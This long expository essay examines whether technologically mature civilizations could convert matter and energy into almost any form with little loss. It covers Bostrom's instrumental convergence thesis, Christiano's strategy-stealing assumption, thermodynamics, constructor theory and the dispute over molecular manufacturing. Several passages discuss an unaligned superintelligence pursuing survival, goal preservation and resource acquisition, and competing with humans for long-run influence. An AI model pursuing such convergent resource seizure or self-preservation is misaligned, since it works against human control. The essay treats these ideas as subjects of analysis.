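# Technological maturity and the convertibility of matter and energy

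## The claim and what depends on it

The convertibility of matter and energy is the degree to which their owner can change them from one form to another with little loss of energy, matter and time. Today, people can melt down a steel bridge and roll the metal into car doors, but they can't turn it into food. Some writers on the long-term future expect the range of possible conversions to become very wide at technological maturity, the state in which a civilization's productive capacity and control over nature are close to the physical maximum. If they are right, people could gather resources first and decide much later how to use them.

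### Bostrom's statement

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that with mature technology, basic resources such as time, space, matter and free energy (roughly, energy that can still do useful work) "could be processed to serve almost any goal".

Bostrom asks how to predict the behavior of an artificial agent far more intelligent than any human when nobody knows its goals. Part of his answer is the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that some means are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and acquiring resources.

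The sentence about mature technology comes from Bostrom's discussion of resources. People accumulate wealth largely for social reasons such as status, so one might expect a superintelligence without rivals to stop at a modest stock, perhaps the computers that run its own mind. Bostrom replies that a resource's value depends on its possible uses, which depend on the available technology. An agent with crude tools can do little with an asteroid, but one with mature technology could turn it into living things, computers, backup systems or defenses. At least one of these would help with nearly any goal, even calculating the decimals of pi, so agents with nothing else in common would all have a reason to want the asteroid.

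Bostrom adds that acquiring resources would become much easier once someone could build a self-reproducing space probe, because a single successful launch could start the settlement of a large part of the observable universe. Agents that can't easily acquire resources, or easily convert generic physical resources into useful infrastructure, may not find it worthwhile to expand. Convertibility is therefore important to his argument, but he supports it with examples and doesn't estimate what a conversion would require. He also doesn't define free energy. He counts matter as one of its forms ("matter, and other forms of free energy"), which makes sense if a mature civilization can release the energy bound up in mass.

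### Influence whose use comes later

An argument about keeping human influence alongside powerful AI depends more heavily on the claim. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) imagines a world in which unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, controls 1% of resources and humans control the rest. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources would then end up, in expectation, serving things that humans like. But as Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, observed in a comment on the post, the unaligned AI has only its one goal to pursue, while AI that works for humans has to cope with humans not yet knowing what they want.

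Christiano's answer is the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. "Stealing" is a game theory term for adopting a strategy that the opponent could have used. Money is the easiest case, because an aligned AI can make the same investments as an unaligned one, with the profits going to humans instead. Christiano thought the assumption was not strictly true but was a good enough approximation to act on, and he listed eleven ways it could fail.

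The step from 99% of resources now to 99% of influence later comes from a symmetry argument by Jessica Taylor. In *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, Taylor considers a game in which each of n players chooses an action. These actions and an unknown fact about the environment determine the players' shares, which are never negative and add up to one unit. The game is symmetric, so if two players swapped actions, they would also swap shares. Taylor proves that if a coalition knows its opponents' policy and has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for a whole number k greater than 1, it can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total in expectation, whatever the unknown fact is.

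In the proof for k = 100, one player in every hundred belongs to the opposing coalition. The majority splits into 99 groups, each as large as the opposing coalition, and each group independently follows that coalition's policy. By symmetry, all 100 groups, including the opposing coalition, expect the same share. The opposing coalition can therefore expect at most one hundredth, and the majority gets the rest. The majority needs no better coordination than its opponents, since members have to act together only within each group.

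Taylor notes that in the real world the best way to gain resources depends on an agent's circumstances, so the majority has to copy a way of turning circumstances into a plan. She found it unclear how to extract that from another agent's behavior. A more important limitation for convertibility is that a share in her game is just a number, equally useful to every player and for every purpose. Real resources such as land, factories, fuel and metal each suit some purposes better than others.

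Taylor had dealt with this problem in an earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*. Suppose the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, and people disagree about which, so some buy solar panels that absorb green light and others buy panels that absorb blue. No single number measures how much power each person has, because that depends on which color the sun turns. For a user who is undecided, Taylor proposes copying the market. If 60% of all panels sold absorb green light, the user's AI spends 60% of the panel budget on green and 40% on blue. A user with a tenth of the world's panels then produces a tenth of the world's solar power whichever color the sun turns.

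This keeps the user's relative position, but part of the stock is useless in either future. It also works only because other buyers disagree with one another, so humans who copied a single-minded rival would have no mixture to imitate. If the owners could easily rebuild green panels as blue ones, however, the original choice would hardly matter, and a single number would again fairly measure everyone's power.

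The standard illustration of strategy-stealing has the same dependence. In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, describes a utilitarian competing with an agent that wants only paperclips. The utilitarian does everything the paperclip maximizer does until the end, when one makes paperclips and the other makes whatever produces the most welfare. This works if the resources they win are unprocessed and can be put to many uses. If the paperclip maximizer's best plan is to fill a solar system with steel wire and wire-bending machines from the start, a utilitarian that copies it will also own a solar system of wire, and will have flexible influence only insofar as the wire can be turned into something else.

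Today the copyist could sell the wire. Trade often substitutes for physical conversion, but it requires a buyer who wants wire and owns something the copyist would rather have. Trade also only changes who holds which goods, so when everyone holds the wrong things, somebody has to physically remake them.

### Energy, free energy and entropy

Whether wire can be turned into a hospital with little loss depends partly on thermodynamics. The terms can be illustrated with a charged phone battery that runs a small lamp in a closed, well-insulated room until the battery is flat.

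*Energy* is a quantity whose total stays the same through every change inside an isolated system. A phone battery stores about 15 watt-hours, or 54,000 joules, enough to lift a 70-kilogram person almost 80 meters. When the battery is flat, the room contains the same amount of energy as before, but the 54,000 joules have become heat in the air, the walls and the battery itself.

*Free energy* is the part of a system's energy that can do useful work in its surroundings. Engineers call a closely related quantity exergy. Nearly all of the 54,000 joules were free energy while the battery was charged. Once that energy has spread evenly through the room as heat, almost none of it is free energy, because heat can drive an engine only by flowing from a hotter place to a colder one. People who talk about using up energy usually mean free energy.

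*Entropy* measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system are compatible with its large-scale condition; more precisely, it is proportional to the logarithm of that number. Energy in a charged battery sits in a particular chemical arrangement. The same energy as heat can spread over the molecules of the room in vastly more ways. If the room is at about 300 kelvin (27 °C), its entropy rises by roughly 54,000 / 300 = 180 joules per kelvin. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease, so the warm air will not recharge the battery by itself. Entropy and lost free energy go together:

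free energy lost = temperature of the surroundings × entropy created

Here that is 300 × 180, which gives back the 54,000 joules.

*Negentropy* is how far a system's entropy lies below the maximum possible for its energy. If we count only the battery's charge, the room starts with 180 joules per kelvin of negentropy and ends with none. But the flat battery is still far from equilibrium, because its plastic could burn and some of its atomic nuclei could in principle release much more energy by fusing.

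*Dissipation* is the irreversible loss of free energy, usually as heat released to the surroundings. The lamp dissipates the battery's whole charge. If the battery instead drove a motor that lifted a weight, most of the free energy would be stored in the raised weight, and only the losses in the wires and motor would count as dissipation.

A *reversible process* is the ideal case, without these losses. It creates no entropy and could run backwards, with the falling weight driving the motor as a generator and fully recharging the battery. Real machines can only approach this ideal, often by running slowly. Moving a given amount of charge through a wire produces heat in proportion to the current, so halving the current halves the heat but doubles the time.

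The flat battery also shows that use can deplete free energy without removing matter. Every atom that was in the charged battery is still there. A charger can push the lithium ions back to where they started if it draws at least 54,000 joules of free energy from elsewhere. *Reconversion*, which means taking apart something already built and making something else from its matter, resembles this recharging on a larger scale. The atoms remain available, but every real reconversion permanently dissipates some free energy.

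### Three readings of the claim

Bostrom's sentence could mean several things, but his "almost" suggests he didn't mean that any matter can become anything. If it could, a flat battery could become a loaf of bread, a bar of gold or a mountain, and conservation of energy rules out the mountain.

A more modest reading is that nearly any matter can be turned into nearly anything, however many resources the conversion uses. A civilization would satisfy this reading even if it had to drain a million charged batteries to turn one flat battery into bread.

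The reading that matters most for human influence adds that conversion uses up only a small share of what the owner holds. Bostrom's argument doesn't need this addition, because an agent has reason to seize an asteroid whenever the part that survives conversion is worth more than the resources used to reach it, even if half of the asteroid is wasted. Strategy-stealing does need it. Suppose two groups gather equal resources, but one knew from the beginning what it would need, while the other has to use up half its stock on reconversion. The second group ends up with half as much to use, which is not the "similar amount" of influence that Christiano's assumption requires.

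### The argument in six premises

Neither Bostrom nor Christiano wrote the argument out step by step, so the six premises below are a reconstruction. They are meant to support the conclusion that people can gather resources before they know what the resources are for, and later use nearly all of them for the ends they choose.

1. Technological maturity arrives before the final use of the resources. Otherwise the owners must convert them with cruder tools, and a claim about mature technology does not help them.
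2. A technologically mature civilization can rearrange matter almost at will. It can take apart whatever it has inherited and build what it wants from the pieces.
3. The energy cost is small. Reconversion dissipates only a minor part of the free energy that the owners hold.
4. The time cost is small. Reconversion finishes early enough for the new use to be worth nearly as much as if the owners had built for it from the start. This premise and the one about energy have to hold together, since an owner can often save energy by working slowly.
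5. The owners irreversibly spend little during the interim period, the time between acquiring resources and deciding what they are finally for. Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, raised the worry that humans who copy an AI might use up the very things they later turn out to need. Carlsmith offers an extreme case in "locust-like" agents, which might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster.
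6. The people who choose the ends still control the holdings when they choose. Matter can be perfectly convertible and belong to someone else.

The premises about reconversion losses and interim energy use can each be partly true, and the fractions of energy retained multiply. If owners reach the moment of choice with 80% of their original free energy and then lose a tenth of that in reconversion, they have 72% left for the purpose they chose. Control of the holdings is a separate matter, because losing it could defeat the purpose of waiting even if no energy were lost.

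## What technological maturity means

The argument for gathering resources first and choosing their use later assumes that technological maturity arrives before the resources go to their final use. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines maturity as having capabilities that give a level of economic productivity and "control over nature close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved".

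Technological maturity depends on a civilization's abilities rather than its possessions, so one whose stars had all burned out could still be mature, though it would have few resources left to use. The definition also includes productivity, so a mature civilization must be able to make things efficiently. Bostrom describes better technology, at its simplest, as a more efficient way of turning given inputs into valued outputs. By that measure, a civilization that could turn steel wire into hospital beds, but lost nine tenths of the energy to avoidable waste, would still be well short of maturity.

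### The completion conjecture

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), holds that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A possible technology is one consistent with physical laws and material constraints. If the conjecture is right, a civilization that continues these efforts will get most of the way to technological maturity.

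On this view, research priorities affect when a capability arrives but not whether it does. A society might never fund asteroid mining, for instance, but keep improving rockets and robots for other purposes until mining an asteroid takes little extra effort.

Bostrom points out that the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some technology might be physically possible but so hard to develop that even endless effort would not produce it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. One can also accept the conjecture but doubt that its condition will be met, because research might stop before the work is complete.

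Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't guarantee technological maturity. A civilization could have every important basic capability and still use ten times as much energy as necessary to exercise each one. That difference could determine whether waiting is worthwhile for someone who hopes to rebuild a solar system's worth of wire.

### Deutsch's principle

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, defends a principle that sounds stronger. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), as quoted in Nat Eliason's notes on the book, he divides all conceivable physical transformations into those that the laws of nature forbid and those that are "achievable, given the right knowledge". On this view, some possible technology could bring about any transformation that physics permits.

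Deutsch (2012) argues in *Constructor Theory* that people could achieve any transformation the laws of nature allow, given enough knowledge and wealth. If they fail only because they lack knowledge or wealth, the principle holds. If an obstacle would stop them whatever they knew, that fact would itself be a law of nature, so the transformation was forbidden after all.

The argument depends on a broad idea of what counts as a law, and it doesn't help much to determine which transformations are permitted. Someone who thinks no technology will ever cheaply separate a thoroughly mixed heap of scrap can agree with Deutsch and add that an undiscovered law must forbid it.

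Deutsch's principle covers far more than Bostrom's conjecture, since it applies to every transformation and not only to important basic capabilities. But it concerns what can be achieved given the right knowledge, and doesn't predict that anyone will acquire that knowledge. Some permitted technology may therefore be too hard to find. For example, anyone who knows the combination to a thousand-digit lock can open it in a few minutes, while someone who has to try combinations one by one will still be trying when the stars burn out.

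The two philosophies also seem to disagree about whether there is a maximum to approach. The Marginalian (2011) quotes a passage in which Deutsch asks whether progress must end, in catastrophe or in some kind of completion, and answers that it is unbounded. The disagreement matters less for convertibility, which only requires that efficiency approach a maximum. People could go on inventing new things to make forever while the energy they need to extract a ton of iron from its ore settles near a thermodynamic minimum.

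### Possible transformations

Deutsch's principle requires an exact account of what it means for a transformation to be possible. He and the physicist Chiara Marletto have tried to give one in constructor theory, a proposal to express the laws of physics as statements about which transformations can and cannot be brought about, and why.

A *task*, in this theory, is a list of input states paired with acceptable output states. A *constructor* is anything that can turn those inputs into acceptable outputs and remain able to do it again. Catalysts, heat engines and factories all come close, but no real machine is a perfect constructor, because all machines make errors and wear out. Deutsch therefore calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or how well that thing could keep its ability to do so. *Tests of constructor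 theory* (Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral, 2026) uses essentially the same definition.

A constructor must remain able to repeat its task, so the fuel it uses up cannot count as part of it. Suppose a machine with a built-in battery can run a hundred times. After the hundredth run it cannot run again, so it was not a constructor before that run. The ninety-ninth run therefore did not leave a constructor behind either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier run. The machine without its battery can qualify as a constructor, but only for a task that lists a charged battery among its inputs.

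A full description of a task has to include the energy source and the waste. In Deutsch's example, turning the Eiffel Tower into a billion toy models of itself becomes a proper task once we restate it as turning a structure with the tower's specification into toy models and waste products, using a specified source of energy.

Deutsch also conjectures that possible tasks can always be chained into a larger possible task when the output of each matches the input of the next. If a civilization can reduce wire to purified iron, and can make beams from purified iron, it can make beams from wire. A few well-chosen intermediate materials could therefore connect many starting objects to many products. Deutsch concedes that this composition principle may be only approximately true.

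A task can be possible even when its reverse is not. Work can be turned entirely into heat, for example, but the reverse task is impossible. For a subtler case, Marletto and colleagues describe an experiment that used single photons as qubits, the two-state systems of quantum computing. In the underlying model, a qubit interacts weakly with a long row of other qubits, one after another, and gradually takes on their state. The row can serve as a constructor for turning a pure state (fully specified) into a mixed state (partly random), but not for the reverse, even though the equations that govern each interaction work equally well in both directions.

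*Possible* here therefore means more than "compatible with the equations of motion". According to *Counterfactuals in Macroscopic Quantum Physics* (2025), a process can be a dynamically allowed trajectory and still be an impossible task, because nothing can reliably cause it in a cycle without an irreducible change to the environment. The owner of a solar system full of wire therefore can't infer from the ease of making wire that unmaking it will be easy. Unmaking it may be possible only as part of a larger task that also uses fresh fuel and produces waste heat.

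The closest thing in constructor theory to the toolkit of a mature civilization is a universal constructor, a programmable machine that can perform every task that any other programmable constructor can. With the right program, it would maintain itself and find its own power and raw materials. Deutsch thinks such a machine is plausible. A programmable robot that can handle objects as humans do could presumably build anything that human engineers can be told how to build, so it could perform every task that humans could. If it could not perform some possible task, nonhuman beings with the necessary knowledge could presumably build a robot that could. The two robots, joined by a device that passes each job to the right one, would form a single constructor able to do everything that either could. Marletto and colleagues expect that someone will derive from the principles of constructor theory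 that a universal constructor is possible, but nobody has done so yet, and the principles are conjectures.

Deutsch defines wealth as the set of transformations that an entity could perform without creating new knowledge, and he predicts that once universal constructors exist, wealth will consist almost entirely of knowledge. This prediction is overstated for two groups that divide a finite number of stars between them, because if both have the same programs, the group with more free energy can carry out more of them.

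### Whether the claim is true by definition

If maturity means nearly the greatest feasible control over matter, then by definition a mature civilization can carry out nearly every feasible conversion. This would be true even in a universe where hardly any conversions were feasible. For example, if the laws of physics made alloying irreversible, a civilization could be technologically mature and still be unable to separate its alloys into their component metals.

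The objection doesn't apply to what Bostrom wrote, which is that mature technology could make basic resources serve almost any goal. That might well be false in the universe of permanent alloys, so his claim is a substantive one about how much technology can achieve in our universe. But the objection does show that calling technology "mature" provides no evidence about what it can do, so finding out whether a steel structure could become a hospital requires studying the properties of steel.

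Bostrom recommends estimating the ceiling through what the engineer Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science, which uses computer simulation and derivation from established physical laws to study systems that nobody can yet build. He accepts that it won't always give a definite answer. Deutsch thought the debates he knew had more to do with the participants' intuitions than with science, including the one over "molecular assemblers", proposed machines that would build objects molecule by molecule. He argued that physics in its usual form can rule a task out but can't show that it is possible until somebody has designed a constructor for it.

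This makes the upper limits on technology easier to establish than the lower ones. Conservation of energy permanently rules out some conversions, while others are known to be possible because blast furnaces and living cells already perform them. Much of what Bostrom's claim requires lies in between, in conversions that no known law forbids and no existing machine performs.

### Possible, but at what cost?

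A transformation can be possible and still require enormous resources. Deutsch remarks that the simplest constructor for making a single Higgs particle out of hydrogen atoms may well be a particle accelerator kilometers across. His definition of performing a task also excludes building the constructor and collecting the materials for it. He calls a task that includes this work "pharaonic", after the biblical pharaoh who ordered Israelite slaves to find their own materials for making bricks. An ordinary task counts as possible only if its constructor can be built starting from naturally occurring resources, but Deutsch sets no limit on how much the building may consume.

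The reply is that one can write the budget into the task. Deutsch considers turning a mass *m* of hydrogen into at least a mass *M* of gold, using energy of at most *E*. Relativity makes this task impossible if

*E* < (*M* − *m*)*c*²,

where *c* is the speed of light, because any mass in the gold that did not come from the hydrogen has to come from the energy supplied. Real machines would presumably need much more than this minimum. For a fixed amount of gold, one could draw a chart with the hydrogen supplied on one axis and the energy allowed on the other. The line between possible and impossible tasks on that chart would also show the least energy that any amount of hydrogen requires.

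The same can be done for time, and the 2011 wording of Deutsch's principle already refers to transformations "in a given time with given resources". The useful question is then whether a million tons of wire can be turned into a hospital within ten years using a stated supply of free energy. Constructor theory makes the question precise, but the answer depends on the actual materials and machines.

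The resources needed to build a constructor matter less the more the machine is used. Deutsch treats the resources needed to program a constructor for a new task as a fixed overhead, however many times it performs the task. A civilization rebuilding a solar system would repeat similar operations on an enormous number of similar parts, so the overhead per ton could become tiny. Someone with a single unusual object to convert would benefit much less.

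### If maturity never comes

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau, and a posthuman condition. Extinction would end progress toward mature technology, repeated collapses could keep forcing it to start over, and a plateau might leave a civilization permanently short of the technology that physics allows.

A civilization might also decide against some technologies. In a footnote to his 2012 paper, Bostrom asks why a superintelligent "singleton", an agent without serious rivals that can set global policy alone, might decline to develop one:

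- It may foresee no use for the technology.
- The development cost may be too high for the expected benefit, particularly if the agent cares much less about the future than about the present.
- One of its final values may require it to abstain from that line of development.
- It may doubt its own stability and fear what rebels or successor states would do with the technology.
- It may have made a binding commitment not to develop it.

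People who have not yet chosen their ends could hardly say that they foresee no use for convertibility, since it is valuable to them because they are undecided. Fear of instability is a more serious reason to forgo it. A machine that can turn scrap into almost anything can presumably make weapons, so a cautious world government might prefer to do without it. Bostrom notes that a singleton would also avoid the arms races that give rivals a reason to develop technologies they would otherwise not pursue.

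None of this makes the convertibility claim false, since it concerns what mature technology could do if it existed. The argument for waiting doesn't require full maturity, only a particular group of abilities, which is more likely to be developed than every feasible technology. A civilization that could dismantle and rebuild its own structures using few resources would have most of what it needed, even if it had never cured aging or sent a ship to another star.

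There is no comparable reply to the risk of extinction. People who use their resources today get something from them, even with crude tools, but people who wait risk getting nothing. They can't estimate that risk from the convertibility claim.

### The gap before maturity

Even if mature technology is certain to arrive, people will use resources before it does. They already burn oil and scatter small amounts of rare metals through discarded phones. A group competing with an unaligned AI may have to build factories, power plants and defenses long before it can easily turn them into anything else.

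The damage depends on what the early use consumed. As with the flat battery, the atoms remain, so a later civilization could use energy to recover the metals from the phones, but it could not recover the free energy of the burned oil. But a short gap would leave most of the largest stores almost untouched. The Sun should keep shining for about five billion years, so a thousand-year wait would take up only about one five-millionth of that time.

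This reply applies better when groups can wait peacefully than when they are competing. A group that holds the wrong machines at a critical moment may lose them to a rival before it can convert them. The copying strategy that Christiano relies on therefore has to work with immature technology first.

The danger of the gap depends partly on its length, which AI might shorten. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI capable of research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They reason that human research effort grows slowly, while the amount of intellectual work AI can do grows much faster. Once AI's contribution rivals that of humans, total research effort would grow far more quickly than it ever has.

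In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are skeptical of such rapid change. They expect the effects of AI to unfold over decades, because organizations adapt slowly and developers learn many things only from real-world experience. The need for such experience would matter especially for machines that take apart large structures, since their designers would have to test them on actual materials.

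Both views concern the speed of progress, and neither establishes how far away maturity is. If maturity is a thousand years away at the present pace, reaching it would still take a century with progress ten times faster. People could lose control of what they were saving in that time, even though a century is very short compared with the life of a star.

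## Rearranging atoms: molecular manufacturing and the dispute over it

A civilization that wants to turn steel wire into a hospital has to break down the wire and then build the hospital from the material. The most ambitious proposal for the second step is molecular manufacturing, in which programmable machines make objects by guiding individual molecules into chosen positions. Its main author is the engineer Eric Drexler, whose theoretical applied science Bostrom recommends for estimating the limits of technology.

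In *Molecular engineering* (1981), Drexler argued that people who could design proteins would be able to make molecular machinery that positions reactive molecules with atomic precision. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), he moved on to much stiffer, diamond-like machines. He expanded the thesis into the book *Nanosystems* (1992).

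### How the machines would work

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the desktop factory that Drexler outlined. The factory takes in a solution of small organic molecules and first sorts them. A rotor has pockets around its rim, each shaped to bind one kind of molecule. A pocket picks up a molecule from the solution and carries it inside the factory, where a rod pushes it out. Pockets occasionally pick up the wrong molecule, so a series of rotors repeats the selection until almost no other molecules get through.

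Other machinery attaches each molecule to a tool tip and makes its exposed end reactive, for instance by removing an atom that kept it from bonding. The molecule sits in a vacuum inside the factory, because in a liquid it would soon combine with whatever it bumped into. The tool keeps it away from everything except its target.

The machine then presses the tip against a chosen site on the workpiece, and a bond forms between the molecule and the workpiece. When the tool pulls back, the bond between the tool and the molecule breaks if it is the weaker of the two. This way of directing chemical reactions by mechanical positioning is called mechanosynthesis. Drexler compared the tool to a stapler that holds a single staple, because it needs reloading after every use.

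Mills would do most of this work. Each mill would carry its tips on belts and rollers and repeat a single operation, like a station on a bottling line. For unusual parts, the factory would use manipulators, programmable robot arms about 100 nanometers long, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair.

The mills produce blocks up to a micron (a thousandth of a millimeter) across. Manipulators join these into larger blocks, which bigger manipulators join in turn. The system has ten stages, each with larger and slower machines than the one before.

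### The design estimates

Drexler estimated that a desktop factory weighing about a kilogram could make a one-kilogram object about 20 centimeters across in roughly an hour. If it could make all its own components, it could copy itself in the same time. These figures and the ones below are calculations about a machine that nobody has built.

A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. Chris Phoenix points out in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) that a single device placing a million atoms per second would need more than a billion years to build one gram. To build a kilogram in an hour, the factory would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ such devices. But according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, one of Drexler's arms would contain only about ten million atoms, including its supports. If arms did all the work, the factory would need only a little over two grams of them. The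 hard part is getting each arm to work a million times per second. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that looked into the proposal, lists that rate among the book's figures, along with a slightly looser production time of under 10,000 seconds per kilogram.

Estimates of the energy molecular manufacturing would use differ by a factor of a thousand. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites *Nanosystems* for a range from about 10⁵ joules per kilogram, for nearly reversible mills, to about 10⁸ joules per kilogram, for the chemical transformations involved. The lower figure is about two charges of a phone battery, and the higher about 1,850. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), Freitas explains that the lower figure assumes somebody will develop a full set of reliable, nearly reversible reactions. He cites Ralph Merkle's view that essentially all the proposals at that time were quite dissipative.

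The error rate depends partly on heat, which makes every part of a machine vibrate. A simple model treats the arm as a spring with sideways stiffness *k*. At absolute temperature *T*, the probability that its tip is more than a distance *r* from where it should be is

*P* = exp(−*kr*² / 2*k*_B*T*),

where *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant. For an arm with a stiffness of 25 newtons per meter at room temperature, the probability of being off by more than a tenth of a nanometer (about two thirds of the length of a carbon-carbon bond) is around 10⁻¹³. An arm half as stiff would miss by that much about three times in ten million. This is why Drexler made his arms short and thick.

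He calculated that an arm could steer a molecule to the correct end of a carbon-carbon double bond with an error rate of perhaps 10⁻¹⁵. For a simpler "minimal assembler", Freitas and Merkle report that an error rate as high as 10⁻⁸ would be acceptable. A diamond block one micron across contains about 1.8 × 10¹¹ atoms. If each atom took one operation, an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ would leave a mistake in about one block in 5,700. A rate of 10⁻⁸ would leave about 1,800 mistakes in every block, which a wall panel could tolerate but a tiny bearing might not.

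### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines could never work. A chemical reaction involves several atoms around the place where the bond forms, and Smalley thought a machine would need a separate finger to control each one. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger strongly enough to be lifted may not come off in the right place.

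Drexler replied in an open letter on the website of the Foresight Institute, which he had co-founded to promote nanotechnology. He wrote that his machines "neither have nor need" such fingers. The machines would position whole reactive molecules, and the atoms would then rearrange themselves as in any chemical reaction. Enzymes already work this way, as do ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins.

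In December 2003, *Chemical & Engineering News* printed this letter and three more in an exchange between Drexler and Smalley. Smalley now accepted that a machine could do precise chemistry with something like an enzyme or ribosome. The Foresight Institute, which was not neutral, emphasized this concession. But Smalley asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would replace damaged ones. He also argued that enzymes need water, so a machine that depended on them could not make steel or crystalline silicon.

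Drexler answered that he had cited enzymes only to show that precise chemistry doesn't need fingers. His factory would be dry and contain no enzymes. Its conveyors and arms would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were supposed to meet. In the last letter, Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together does not make them react in the intended way. The atoms have to move along a particular path, and an enzyme guides them with many contacts that a simple arm lacks.

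Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was criticizing a machine that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's objection about water also does not apply to a dry factory. His last point was stronger. Even if an arm can hold a molecule in exactly the right place, the wrong bond may form or break, so chemists would have to find a reliable reaction for each kind of step. In 2003 nobody could determine by experiment how many such reactions there are.

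### The National Research Council's review

Soon afterwards, the National Research Council reviewed the US government's nanotechnology program in *A Matter of Size* (2006). The council concluded that theoretical calculations about molecular manufacturing were possible, but that the eventual range of reactions, error rates, speed and thermodynamic efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time" (reproduced in the blog post *molecular manufacturing*, 2010). It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory.

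This was a much milder verdict than Smalley's, since the council did not call the machines impossible. But it is a problem for anyone using Drexler's figures to show that matter is convertible, because the range of reactions determines what a civilization could make, and the efficiency determines how much it would have left afterwards. A theorist can be badly wrong about both even after showing that a design breaks no known law.

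### Moving single atoms

Researchers have moved single atoms with scanning tunneling microscopes since 1990, when two IBM scientists spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface. The microscope holds a sharp tip just above a surface and measures a tiny electric current between them, and the same tip can drag atoms. But xenon atoms attach only weakly to cold metal, and building something solid requires forming strong chemical bonds and eventually working in three dimensions.

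Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, came closer to what Drexler had in mind. They work for CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company, and Freitas and Merkle are among their co-authors. In their inverted microscope, the workpiece is the broad, flat end of the probe, and upright molecules on the surface facing it serve as both microscope tips and tools. Each tool carries a pair of carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom.

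To place a pair, the researchers first knock two hydrogen atoms off the silicon workpiece with voltage pulses, which leaves two reactive sites. They remove the iodine cap from a tool, line the tool up with the sites and switch off the voltage. Then they move the workpiece toward the tool and back, taking an image after each attempt and going 50 picometers (0.05 nanometers) further each time. When the image changes, the carbon pair has probably left the tool. They check the result with a fresh tool, since each one delivers only one pair.

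The largest pattern was an X of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. The team also built two four-atom chains side by side by adding a second pair to each of two existing pairs. The researchers repeated every step of that sequence many times:

| Step | Successes | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Place the first carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
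| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

If the steps are independent, all four steps needed to build a structure of eight carbon atoms succeed about 70% of the time. At 93% per step, a hundred-step sequence would succeed less than once in a thousand tries, unless the machine could find and repair its mistakes.

The experiments ran at 4 kelvin, where thermal vibration is very small, so most of these failures can't be the kind that stiff arms prevent. In nine of the 351 attempts, for example, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the surface instead of delivering its carbon. This is close to Smalley's last objection. But the "sticky fingers" problem he raised was manageable in this case, because the tool's bond to the carbon pair usually broke before the pair's new bond to the workpiece, even though the team calculated that the two bonds were almost equally strong.

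Cowie and colleagues don't report how long a step takes. As an illustration, a transfer that took ten minutes, including imaging, would be about 600 million times slower than the million operations per second that Drexler estimated. Much of that time would go into checking the result, which a mature machine might do far less often. Still, nobody has demonstrated anything near Drexler's estimated speed, or shown that one tool molecule can reload itself and work again.

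### Self-assembly and living cells

Chemists can build much larger structures by letting the parts assemble themselves. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, about 200 short DNA strands fold one long strand of some 7,000 bases into a shape about 100 nanometers across. The strands fold this way because matching sequences stick together. The shape contains several hundred thousand atoms, and a single batch yields billions of copies within hours, though the share of well-formed copies varies a lot between designs.

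This approach limits the choice of materials, and errors build up. According to a Foresight Institute summary, the National Research Council found self-assembly feasible for simple devices and materials, but noted that errors become more likely as complexity grows and that nobody had demonstrated self-assembly of more complex ones.

Protein design, the path Drexler recommended in 1981, has since become a practical technology, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Designers can choose an amino acid sequence that folds into a shape unknown in nature and have bacteria make the protein. A bacterium has thousands of ribosomes, each of which adds roughly 10 to 20 amino acids per second and inserts a wrong one about once in several thousand. Drexler's arm would be far faster and more accurate, but no one has built it.

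Living cells therefore prove that molecular machines can turn simple substances into complicated objects and copy themselves while doing so, which means that the laws of physics allow at least some kinds of molecular manufacturing. These machines can also work in bulk. The Foresight Institute's *the spiral of capability* gives the example of plants, which build billions of tons of intricately patterned material.

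But cells don't show that everything Drexler proposed is possible. Zyvex Labs, a company that has worked on atomic precision, notes that bacteria can't make arbitrary three-dimensional structures out of arbitrary materials. They work mostly in water and with a limited set of reactions, and no known organism grows a steel beam or a jet engine. This may be because organisms never needed such things, or because cells can't make them.

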